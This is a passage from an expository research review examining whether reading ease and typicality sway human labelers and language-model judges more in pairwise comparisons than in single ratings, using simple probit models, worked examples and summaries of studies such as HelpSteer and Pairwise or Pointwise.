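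The parameter represents choices in which ease replaces all other information, so ease could affect more than a fifth of choices even when the estimate is 0.2. The parameter may miss cases where a person considers several facts, finds the two cities hard to separate, and then chooses based on ease. A labeler who finds two responses about equally good could do the same.

Hertwig and colleagues also changed how easily people processed some of the names, and people's choices then followed the heuristic more often. This is better evidence that ease itself affects the choice. The increase was smaller among people who better remembered which names the researchers had manipulated, which suggests that people can discount ease when they know where it came from.

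The size of the effect may be different for text. Recognizing a name takes about a second, while reading two responses can take minutes, and the ease of reading changes slightly many times along the way. The 100-millisecond threshold is therefore not much help in estimating how much easier one response must be to read before a reader notices.

### Ease in pairs and alone

Very few studies, if any, appear to have varied the readability of two texts or products and shown them both together and alone. In the experiments on the fluency heuristic, people chose between two names but never judged one alone, so the results cannot show whether seeing a second name made ease more influential. Hsee's experiments compared judging items together with judging them alone, but they varied attributes such as grades, number of entries and distortion, which people could read as numbers and compare at once.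 Readers have no such number for ease, and by the end of the second response they may not clearly remember how easy the first one felt.

Asking for a choice instead of a score may also matter by itself. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* argues that naming a price makes people think of standards outside the options, such as the market price of similar goods, so the other options influence them less. A 1-to-5 scale might similarly remind labelers of other responses they have scored. Ease could then affect a pairwise label more than a score, even if the labeler saw both responses both times.

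## Three ways a comparison could magnify a small difference in ease

If people choose the easier of two responses more often than their single ratings would suggest, they may not be giving ease any extra weight. A choice can turn a slight preference into a win where two ratings on a seven-point scale would have been equal. A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, helps distinguish this effect from a real increase in the influence of ease.

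### A model of perceived value

Suppose that the value a person sees in a response is

*V* = *kQ* + *w*(*E* − *X*) + noise.

*Q* is the quality of the response, *E* is how easy it feels to read, and *X* is the standard of ease. The weights *k* and *w* set how much quality and ease count, and the noise is chance variation between judgments. The earlier model of truth ratings had separate weights for ease and the standard, but one weight for both is enough here.

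Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula for typicality bias, in which a response's reward is the sum of its true usefulness, a weight α times the log of its probability under a base language model, and noise. Using 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The positive values mean that raters favored typical text. But because correctness never differed within a pair, the estimates cannot measure how much correctness raters would give up for typicality, which is the ratio *w*/*k* in the model above.

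When people choose between responses A and B, they pick the one that seems more valuable at that moment. Let Δ*Q* and Δ*E* be A's advantages in quality and ease. If both responses face the same standard, the average difference in value is

*D* = *k*Δ*Q* + *w*Δ*E*.

If the noise in each value is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing A is

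Φ(*D* / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry form described earlier uses a logistic curve instead:

1 / (1 + e^(−*D*/*s*)),

where a larger *s* means more noise. The two curves are usually hard to tell apart in practice, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

### Why a shared standard magnifies nothing

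The standard *X* cancels out for two responses in a pair, as it did for two items in one list, so it does not appear in *D*. A pair would therefore not magnify a difference in ease even if people judged all ease relative to a standard. Reward models trained on pairs have a similar property. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt affect Bradley–Terry probabilities.

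A side-by-side comparison could magnify the difference in ease if the two responses were judged against different standards. In the extreme case, each response is the standard for the other. A's relative ease is then Δ*E* and B's is −Δ*E*, so the gap between them is 2Δ*E*, twice the original difference.

Reading in order would have a weaker effect. Suppose the reader's standard moves a fraction λ of the way toward the ease of the first response before they start the second. If half the readers see A first and half see B first, the average gap is (1 + λ/2)Δ*E*. If λ is 0.2, as in the earlier example of a moving standard, the gap widens by only 10%.

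### Three routes to more wins for the easier response

**A wider felt gap.** The responses feel further apart in ease when people see them together, so Δ*E* grows while the weights stay the same. This happens when people judge the ease of each response against that of the other.

In **reweighting**, ease counts for more relative to quality, so *w*/*k* rises. People might give ease more weight, or they might give quality less because they don't notice a difference in it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the second possibility by multiplying the true difference in reward by the labeler's attention to it. A large difference that is hard to notice can then produce choices near 50–50, as a small one would. The model treats a preference for familiar formats separately, so that preference can decide the choice when attention to quality is low.

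Reweighting could also favor quality. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favored the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when adjusting one option to match another, with ratings in between. If labelers consider accuracy most important, choosing might therefore increase *k*. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute–Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, found that direct comparison gave more weight to attributes that people can compare precisely, such as price, and less to ones that mean more on their own, such as brand name. Ease of reading is harder to compare precisely than price, so on this account it might count for less in a side-by-side comparison.

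**Tie-breaking.** The felt gap and the weights stay the same, but a choice reveals differences too small to show on a coarse rating scale. Ease would influence people no more than before.

### A worked example

Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is slightly easier to read. On a seven-point scale, their average perceived values are 5.3 and 5.1, and the noise in each judgment has a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two such judgments has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, so people who must choose will pick the easier response with probability Φ(0.2/0.71), or 61%. A logistic curve with the same standard deviation gives 63%.

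Now suppose people rate each response alone and round its value to the nearest whole number. The easier response gets a 5 about 60% of the time and a 6 about 34%, while the other gets a 5 about 67% of the time and a 6 about 21%. If each response gets one rating, the two ratings tie 48% of the time.

The last row of the table adds a choice that allows ties. It follows a rule that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) attributes to Rao and Kupper, in which a judge declares a tie when the difference is below a threshold, here half a point.

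| How people judge | Easier response wins | Tie | Harder response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice without ties | 61% | – | 39% |
| Two single ratings, rounded | 34% | 48% | 18% |
| Choice with ties allowed | 34% | 50% | 16% |

Ease has exactly the same influence in all three rows. The ratings look less decisive than the forced choices because rounding hides the gap in many individual comparisons, but the average ratings still differ by 0.2 points.

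This recovery depends on noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, nearly every rating of either response would be 5, and the averages would differ by only 0.02. People forced to choose would still pick the easier response 92% of the time. A language-model judge that gives nearly the same score on every run could behave like this. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech judge that gave clips identical scores when it rated them singly but preferred the louder clip in pairs. Equal averages on a coarse scale are therefore weak evidence that two responses seem equally good.

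### Making the easier response worse

An experimenter can separate reweighting from tie-breaking by making the easier response just enough worse to cancel its advantage. In the example, lowering its quality by an amount worth 0.2 points gives both responses an average value of 5.1. If a choice only breaks ties, each response should win half the time. If seeing the responses together doubles the weight on ease, the easier response gains 0.4 points from its ease and loses 0.2 from its quality, and people choose it 61% of the time even though its quality is lower.

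This test also guards against mistaking less noise for larger weights, since choices depend on the size of the weights relative to the noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in value and reduces a 90% rate of correct labels to 75%. Noise may well differ between ratings and choices. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, and the experts agreed more closely when choosing between paintings than when rating them from 1 to 5.

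The next table shows how often people would choose the easier response under different changes. The last column gives the quality loss, in points on the original scale, at which they would choose it half the time.

| What changes in the pair | Equal quality | Easier response worse by 0.2 | Loss that gives 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except tie-breaking | 61% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Noise halves | 71% | 50% | 0.2 |
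| Weight on ease doubles | 71% | 61% | 0.4 |
| Felt gap in ease doubles | 71% | 61% | 0.4 |
| Weight on quality halves | 61% | 56% | 0.4 |

Pairs of equal quality can mislead because they show the same rise to 71% whether people give ease more weight or merely judge more consistently. They also show no change when people give quality less weight, because the two options don't differ in quality. Measuring the loss of quality that balances the advantage in ease avoids both problems, since that loss depends on *w*Δ*E*/*k* and not on the noise.

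Allison, in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warns that the coefficients in models of choices between two options mix the effect of interest with unexplained variation. One remedy is to compare ratios of coefficients, because the unexplained variation affects both coefficients equally and cancels out. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening* recommends this for studies of patients' choices.

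Tie-breaking can also magnify the influence of ease. Suppose people treat any difference in quality smaller than half a point as a tie, and then always pick the easier response. They pick it unless the other response seems more than half a point better, as if ease were worth a half-point bonus. If ease was worth only 0.2 points in single ratings, the side-by-side comparison has magnified its influence, and the test would show this. Varying the difference in ease could identify such a rule, because the bonus would stay the same however much easier one response was, as long as people could tell which was easier.

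### Finding the balancing point

Experimenters could write several versions of the easier response, each leaving out a little more useful content than the last, and find the one that gets the same average rating as the harder response when each is rated alone. Then they could ask people to choose between those two. They would not need to measure quality in advance.

The two responses in each pair have to be accurately matched on their single ratings. A 100-point scale would reduce rounding error, and a fresh set of ratings should confirm the match, because a pair may tie once by luck. The raters should also see easy and hard responses mixed together. Otherwise the single ratings might understate the influence of ease, as in uniform lists, and even an ordinary choice between the two responses would seem to magnify it.

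If the easier response still wins more than half the choices, either the perceived difference in ease has grown or ease has gained weight relative to quality. Choices alone cannot separate these explanations, because choices depend on the weight *w* multiplied by the perceived difference Δ*E*. Xing proves a similar result for attention and reward, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

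Asking about ease separately might help. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked judges, mostly language models, which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from the weights. But these comparisons record only which response is clearer, not by how much. If seeing two responses side by side made the clearer one feel even clearer, the method would count the change as extra weight on clarity. An experiment on ease would need graded ratings of how easy each response felt, both alone and in a pair.

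### Which measurements can show magnification

Tie rates cannot show whether a comparison magnified a small difference in ease, because they depend on how small a difference people count as a tie. In the worked example, allowing ties reduced the easier response's share of all judgments from 61% to 34% without changing anyone's opinion of either response.

Dropping the ties can instead make single ratings appear to magnify the difference in ease. The easier response wins 66% of the untied comparisons between single ratings, compared with 61% of forced choices. If people choose with ties allowed, the easier response wins 68% of the untied choices. Developers sometimes discard ties before training a reward model on choices, as Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did in *Peering Through Preferences*. In the example, discarding ties would raise the difference between the two responses' Bradley–Terry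 scores from 0.45 to 0.73.

Counting the labels that change is no better as a measure of ease's influence. Suppose people first rate the two responses alone and later choose between them, with fresh noise each time. In 48% of cases they rate the responses equally and then choose a winner, and in another 24% they choose the response they rated lower. So 72% of the labels change even though ease has no more influence than before. Some labels change even when the question stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated a side-by-side comparison picked the same side only 68% of the time.

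The direction of the changes is more informative than their number, but only if the easier response is worse in some pairs. Reduced noise could explain a shift toward the easier response in pairs of equal quality, but not in pairs whose responses were rated equally when judged separately.

The balancing point may differ between kinds of pairs, because a second response can make some differences in quality easier to judge but not others. Xing's analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two language models, gives some reason to expect this. If every response had one fixed score, the log odds of the choices would sum to zero around any loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. The votes departed from this rule by more than chance would explain. The departures need not involve ease, but they are a reason to estimate the balancing point separately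 for errors that labelers can check and those they can't.

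## People rating and comparing AI responses

People who score AI responses one at a time often disagree with people who choose between the same responses. In an early study, the scores and choices agreed on only 41% of pairs. But most of the disagreements involved a tie, and people who used the same method also often disagreed with one another.

Other research has found that people favor typical text even when they score each response separately, so this preference does not depend on having to choose between responses. Whether choosing makes it stronger remains unclear, because these studies did not vary how easy the same responses were to read in both separate scoring and side-by-side comparison.

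### Five hundred pairs judged both ways

Bansal and colleagues had people judge 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the responses in pairs, picking the better one or calling the two equal. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and checked whether the second group had picked the response that the first group scored higher.

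| | Choosers called a tie | Choosers picked the first response | Choosers picked the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First response rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second response rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Rating and choosing gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Raters favored one response and choosers the other in only 14.2% of pairs. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same response about two thirds of the time.

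Ties were more common in the ratings (40.8%) than in the choices (30.9%), as one would expect if choosing reveals differences too small to show on a seven-point scale. The procedure may also have contributed. The tie button was marked "Use Sparingly," which discouraged choosers from calling a tie. And when Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among raters, they averaged three ratings and rounded the result, so 4.67 and 5.33 would both become 5. If they did the same here, rounding created some of the ties in the ratings.

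### Disagreement among people using the same method

Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among people choosing between responses by comparing the majority choice of three people with the choice of a fourth. They counted half a match when only the majority or only the fourth person called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The 40.6% agreement between ratings and choices was calculated without half matches, and counting ties the same way raises it to about 63%.

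By this measure, raters agreed with choosers about as well as choosers agreed with one another, so noise could explain much of the gap between the methods, though perhaps not all of it. Combining several people's answers cancels some of the noise, so two panels of three should agree more closely than a panel and a single person. A fairer baseline would compare two separate panels of choosers.

Neither level of agreement is high. Given how often each group gave ties and wins, chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement under the half-credit rule.

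Raters and choosers disagreed more often about responses of similar quality. When both picked the same winner, its average rating was 1.58 points higher than the other response's. The gap was 1.28 points when the choosers preferred the lower-rated response and 1.29 when they called a tie.

Close choices are also less stable than clear ones. In a test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated side-by-side comparisons after three days. They picked the same response again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better," but only 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better." The 59% figure comes from just 29 judgments, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

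A slight difference in ease of reading should matter most in these close pairs, and detecting its influence takes many labels. A study with 500 independent choices has an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to about 56%. Having the same chance of detecting a shift to 53%, the size of the shared bias in the earlier illustration, would take about 2,200 choices.

Another result suggests that rating responses and choosing between them differ by more than noise. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. People judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, the choice-trained model's selections won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's 39.2%, and unselected Alpaca responses 33.9%. When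 people rated the responses instead, both sets of selections improved on the unselected responses by about the same amount, 4.3 and 5.0 points.

People therefore seem to have rewarded something when choosing between responses that they did not reward when rating them. But each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, and the experiment does not show what that something was.

### Do raters or choosers prefer dense answers?

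Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when choosing between responses, though their main worked example suggests the opposite. The abstract's claim, if correct, would be directly relevant to ease of reading, because dense text is usually harder to read.

The task in that example was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people and the word "peeling." One response was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges. The other was a denser, rambling story about an orange, a knife and a sip of juice that revealed the answer. Two of three choosers preferred the story, and one of them called the short response "kind of boring in comparison." The raters scored the story 2, 1 and 2 and the short response 4, 4 and 5, mainly because the story broke more of the instructions.

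A second example doesn't clearly involve ease either. Bansal and colleagues write that a chooser found the losing response "a bit unnatural" compared with the winner, but the chooser had applied the phrase to both responses and had voted for the one that lost.

The larger dataset does not suggest an effect in either direction. The responses that people chose averaged 49.5 words, the same as the ones they rejected, and the average length stayed between 45 and 50 words for responses rated from 2 to 7. Length is only a rough measure of density, but if people generally preferred dense answers under one method, that preference would probably have affected these figures.

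### Separate scores for responses seen together

The operators of the French government's public comparison site argue in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) that pairwise comparison makes linguistic and stylistic differences "more salient than isolated interactions." The site has collected more than 250,000 votes, and users can also react to individual messages. Neither kind of feedback can test the claim, because the site shows the responses in pairs.

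In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of seeing responses side by side, because they used ratings in both settings. They had judges see two responses together and score each from 1 to 7, then compared the winners with those from ratings of single responses. The winners differed in 58% of 500 comparisons, about as often as ratings and choices disagreed. Bansal and colleagues conclude that judges attend to different qualities when they see a pair.

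That would mean the second response matters even when nobody has to choose between the two. However, the researchers do not specify whether people or GPT-3.5-Turbo gave these scores. They also do not report how often two rounds of single ratings would disagree. If that rate were also close to 58%, seeing the second response would have made no difference.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had people rate two responses to the same prompt one after the other, because their early analysis suggested that this gave better-calibrated scores. A rater who has read both responses can make sure that the scores reflect a large difference in quality. The same reasoning would apply to ease of reading, so a rater who gave the first response a 4 and finds the second slightly smoother has a reason to give the second a 5.

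Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared scores with choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The same people scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which response was better and by how much. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair.

The choices followed the scores closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness and the strength of preference. Yet in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, people consistently preferred one response. Seeing the second response cannot explain this, because people had seen both responses before scoring or choosing. They seem to have been breaking ties left by a coarse five-point scale.

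The correlation probably overstates how well ratings and choices would agree if people made them separately. People who have just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 are unlikely to choose the second, and dropping the most divergent answers removed some noise. Before this filtering, people's preferences agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

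The public data could help show why people preferred one response over another when both had equal helpfulness scores. The same people also scored coherence, which covers how clear a response is and how easy it is to follow. If people choose the response that is easier to follow, they should prefer the more coherent one in more than half of these pairs. Someone who already preferred a response might give it a higher coherence score for that reason, so the coherence scores should come from other people.

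Showing two responses and asking for separate scores is still common. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, had three people score 50 pairs of stories this way, on qualities such as craft and structure. They also collected choices for 30 pairs in a separate study, which did not compare the two methods. Each score in this format applies to a single response, but raters give it while seeing both, which makes it a joint evaluation.

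### The advantage of coming second

When people read two responses in order, the first might set the standard by which they judge the second. In the HelpSteer2 data, people preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They also gave the second a higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% vs. 33.9%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may make a stronger impression, but note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

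Whatever the cause, the second response led by about five percentage points in both the choices and the scores. Choosing between the responses did not widen the lead, at least among people who had already scored both.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, varied which response came first, which ruled out an uneven mix of models as the cause of the order effect. Their 94 participants read or listened to pairs of responses to 100 prompts. They scored each response with a slider that ran from 1 to 100 but hid the number, then picked the better one or declared a tie. A response scored about 2.6 points higher when it came second (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7), with no detectable difference between text and audio.

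This is good evidence of an order effect, but not of a contrast effect in reading ease. If readers judge the second response against the first, it should score higher after a harder one and lower after an easier one. Across many pairs in random order, these effects would tend to cancel. The second response could still gain on average if most responses were harder to read than people expected, because the first would then lower their standard. Researchers could test this by checking whether the second response's score depends on how easy the first one was to read.

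Broukhim and colleagues recorded how people changed their scores, including reversals after hearing both clips. These records could show whether a smoother second response lowers the first one's score.

When people who read the responses picked a winner, the median gap between their two scores was 34 points, compared with an average of 3 points when they declared a tie. So with a fine scale and the option of a tie, people mostly picked winners they had already scored well ahead. Slight differences may matter more when the form requires a winner.

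Comparing text with audio comes closer to changing how people process a response without changing its words. Readers and listeners gave the same response the higher average score for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance. Some of this disagreement is noise, since a single reader's score has an estimated reliability of just 0.24, and the average of about nine readers reaches only 0.74. But a further test found that switching from text to audio changed preferences more than chance would, in different directions for different prompts. Being longer also helped a response more in text than in audio.

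Broukhim and colleagues' results are consistent with an influence of ease but do not isolate it. The researchers did not ask how easy the responses were to follow, and a voice adds tone and pace as well as changing the effort of following them.

### A preference for typical text in separate ratings

The best-known evidence that labelers favor easy text is the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in pairs of equally correct responses. The pairs came from HelpSteer, a dataset of ratings of individual responses. The researchers asked whether the response with the higher average log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process.)

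The resulting weights on log-probability were 0.57 and 0.65. At these weights, a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating, or a probability of about 59%. When Zhang and colleagues instead used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the weights fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

Matching on correctness could make the estimate of bias too high or too low. The correctness scale has only five levels, so responses with the same rating can differ in accuracy. If the more typical response is also more accurate, the estimate would include a preference for accuracy. Ease of processing may also have raised the correctness ratings themselves, as it raises judgments of truth in trivia experiments. A smooth response with a raised rating would then be matched with a more accurate one, and the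 estimate would miss part of the bias.

The raters didn't have to choose between responses, so the preference for typical text cannot depend on a forced choice, but they may have seen competing responses. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that people rated each response independently, unlike in the usual comparisons. Yet the instructions told raters to expect a prompt and "a variable number of outputs," and the training examples showed two or three responses to the same prompt. The dataset has four responses per prompt, and if raters saw all four together, they could compare them even though they scored each one separately.

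The HelpSteer ratings therefore cannot show whether typicality bias would persist if each rater saw only one response. They are better evidence about the effect of the form of the answer than about the effect of seeing alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues also examined four other datasets. For 2,500 pairs from each, they counted how often a base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred response than to the other one. They repeated the count with five base models.

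| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred response was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | Human comparisons | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

The human comparisons show the lowest rates of preference for typical text, whereas one might expect the highest if choosing between responses magnified that preference. The lowest rate, 51.6%, has a margin of error of about two points, so it is compatible with no preference.

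This is weak evidence against magnification, because the datasets differ in much more than the method of judging. For example, summaries of the same post may resemble one another more than answers to an open question do. Zhang and colleagues also could not match these pairs on correctness, so some of the preference may reflect quality.

### Why probability is only a stand-in for ease

Zhang and colleagues call log-probability a "tractable proxy" for typicality, which they connect to research on fluency and mere exposure. Log-probability is plausibly linked to how easy a response feels to read, because predictable wording usually takes less effort. But no one, including the HelpSteer raters, reported how easy the responses felt.

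The probability a language model assigns to a text doesn't always match how easy the text is to read. A model trained on millions of legal disclaimers assigns a high probability to a standard one, but a lay reader may find it hard to follow. An original comparison in plain words can be improbable and still easy to understand. Ease also depends on the reader and the layout, neither of which changes the text's probability.

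A base model learns what is typical mostly from web text, whereas an experienced labeler has also read many AI responses. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model continuations of human-written passages by how much of each appeared word for word in a large collection of older web text. Human continuations overlapped most, followed by those of base models and then those of models trained to act as assistants. Some phrases may therefore be very familiar to a labeler but not especially typical of the text a base model learned from.

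A separate group could rate how easy the HelpSteer responses are to read, to test whether people favor typical text because it is easy. If they do, the weight on log-probability should shrink once the analysis accounts for those ratings. If the weight hardly changes, typical text must appeal to people for some other reason, such as following the conventions of a good answer.

HelpSteer's coherence scores are an imperfect substitute. They correlated with helpfulness at 0.63 in the first dataset and 0.50 in HelpSteer2, where the responses came from stronger models and were nearly all coherent. This resembles the uniform-list experiments, in which ease mattered less when every item was easy.

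But a correlation also falls when one of the variables varies less. Based on the published standard deviations, each extra point of coherence was associated with about 0.81 more points of helpfulness in the first dataset and 0.97 in the second. So we see no sign that raters cared less about clarity when most responses were clear. These figures do not adjust for correctness, which may be correlated with coherence.

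### How the preference reduces the variety of responses

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a modest typicality bias can make a trained model repetitive. In their analysis, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. Without typicality bias, the trained model produces a response *y* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*y*) × exp(*u*(*y*)/β),

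where *p*(*y*) is the response's probability under the base model and *u*(*y*) is its true usefulness.

Typicality bias adds α log *p*(*y*) to the reward. Dividing this by β and taking the exponential gives an extra factor of *p*(*y*) raised to the power α/β. The probability is now proportional to

*p*(*y*)^γ × exp(*u*(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and responses that were already common become more common still. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%:

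| Typicality bias | γ | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| α equal to β | 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| α twice β | 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |

If side-by-side comparison increased α, it would raise γ and so reduce variety, even though people liked all three jokes equally. A weaker penalty for diverging from the base model (a smaller β) would have the same effect.

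The estimate of 0.57 is a weight on the average log-probability per token, while this formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so the estimate must first be divided by the number of tokens. For a response of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The effect on variety could therefore be large or small, depending on the length of the response and on β.

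### When reward models enlarge the bias

A trained model can also favor a trait more strongly than the labelers did. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. In 2,500 pairs from the data used to train four reward models, labelers chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. For jargon the figure was 54.4%.

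To isolate each trait, the researchers had a language model rewrite responses to add the trait, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both versions had any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and language models judged the same pairs. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time.

The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% could occur even if a reward model learned the labels perfectly, so it does not by itself show that the model enlarged the preference for lists. Such a model would score a response with a list higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. If nothing else differed, it would rank the version with a list first every time, because its scores, unlike people's judgments, do not vary from one comparison to the next. Counting a reward model's wins therefore makes any consistent preference look extreme. A fairer test would compare the score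 difference with the one that the labels imply.

This objection does not explain why people mildly disliked these traits when little else differed, while a reward model scored them favorably. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between having more of the trait and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the model. The model probably learned to reward jargon and length for their own sake because they often accompany good answers in the training data.

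Lists are the trait most likely to make a response easier to read, and people and reward models disagreed about them in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half. Jargon probably makes a response harder to read, so the traits that reward models overvalued most were not all ones that make text easier to read. A small bias toward ease in the labels might also lead a reward model to favor another trait that is common in easy text.

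People's preference for lists was also stronger in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a trait more when it is the main difference between two responses. That fits the prediction that ease matters most when the responses are otherwise equal, although different people judged the two sets of pairs.

The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the losing response had the unwanted trait. On average, the share of pairs where the models' choice differed from the human majority's fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already favored lists about as much as people did. Developers who want to correct for a preference for easy-to-read responses would likewise need to know how much of that preference people would endorse.

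## Language models as judges of single responses and of pairs

Language models now do much of the judging that people once did. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, a dataset developers use for training, and leaderboards such as AlpacaEval rank models by another model's choices. A bias in these judges can therefore affect trained models even if people don't share it.

In the main experiment comparing the two methods, rewriting a losing response in a new style changed about 35% of judges' choices between paired responses, but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. Part of this gap arises because judges choosing between two responses pick a winner even when separate scores would tie. But ties can't explain the whole gap, because when the restyled response was also worse, choices became much less accurate and scores did not.

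These results cannot settle what human labelers do, because nobody has measured anything like a feeling of ease in a language model. A model also normally starts each request afresh, so when it scores a single response it cannot compare it with earlier ones, as a person can. This is close to what Hsee and colleagues call pure separate evaluation, which is hard to achieve with a person who scores hundreds of responses. Seeing a second response may therefore affect a model's judgment more than an experienced labeler's.

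### A new style for the losing response

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used six older models' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Four open models acted as judges, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with more than 70 billion. After a judge had evaluated a pair, another model was told to rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but to leave the facts unchanged, even wrong ones. The judge then evaluated the pair again, either by choosing a response (with a tie allowed) or by scoring each response alone from 1 to 7. The table shows how often the rewritten response then won, averaged over the four judges.

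| Style of the rewrite | Separate scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

For every judge and every style, separate scores changed the winner in at most 12% of cases, while pairwise choices changed it in at least 25%.

Oddly, three very different styles had almost the same effect. OpenAI's o3-mini did the rewriting, and some of the originals came from models as weak as Alpaca-13B, so a rewrite might improve a clumsy response whatever style it adds. A neutral rewrite would have shown how many choices change for that reason alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this problem by rewriting both versions of each response. Without a neutral rewrite as a control, it is hard to say how much of the 35% is due to style, though the missing control does not explain why choices changed so much more often than scores.

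The wordy rewrites are also a reason not to attribute these results to ease of reading, since judges that rewarded ease should seldom have preferred them. The instructions called for dense language, technical terms and intricate syntax. One rewrite changed a plain answer about bus passengers to "the initial embarkation at the terminal comprised 15 individuals." Most people would find that harder to read, yet wordiness helped losing responses as much as assertiveness did.

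### Ties between equally good responses

In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting instructions, such as writing in bullet points. They told the judges to consider only whether a response followed these instructions. GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all three and then restyled it, so the two versions should have received the same score.

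The separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge. When the same judges compared the two responses side by side, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs and tended to favor the restyled version. An assertive style swayed the larger judges most, while the smaller ones often favored wordiness.

Tie-breaking could produce this difference without any change in how much style counts, as in the earlier worked example. It could also explain at least part of the gap in the first experiment, because a small gain from style can change which response is chosen even when both scores round to the same number.

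A tie was sometimes the wrong answer, too. In one published example, the instructions forbid the word "no," but the assertive version uses it twice. A judge that scored the two versions equally missed this error, and choosing the assertive version was a worse mistake.

### A worse response in an assertive style

Including a worse response can help separate tie-breaking from reweighting, as in the balancing test described earlier. Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. When the researchers didn't change the style, the two larger judges could identify the better response either by comparing the pair or by scoring each response separately. When the worse response was assertive, choices between the two became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while separate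 scores stayed about as accurate as before.

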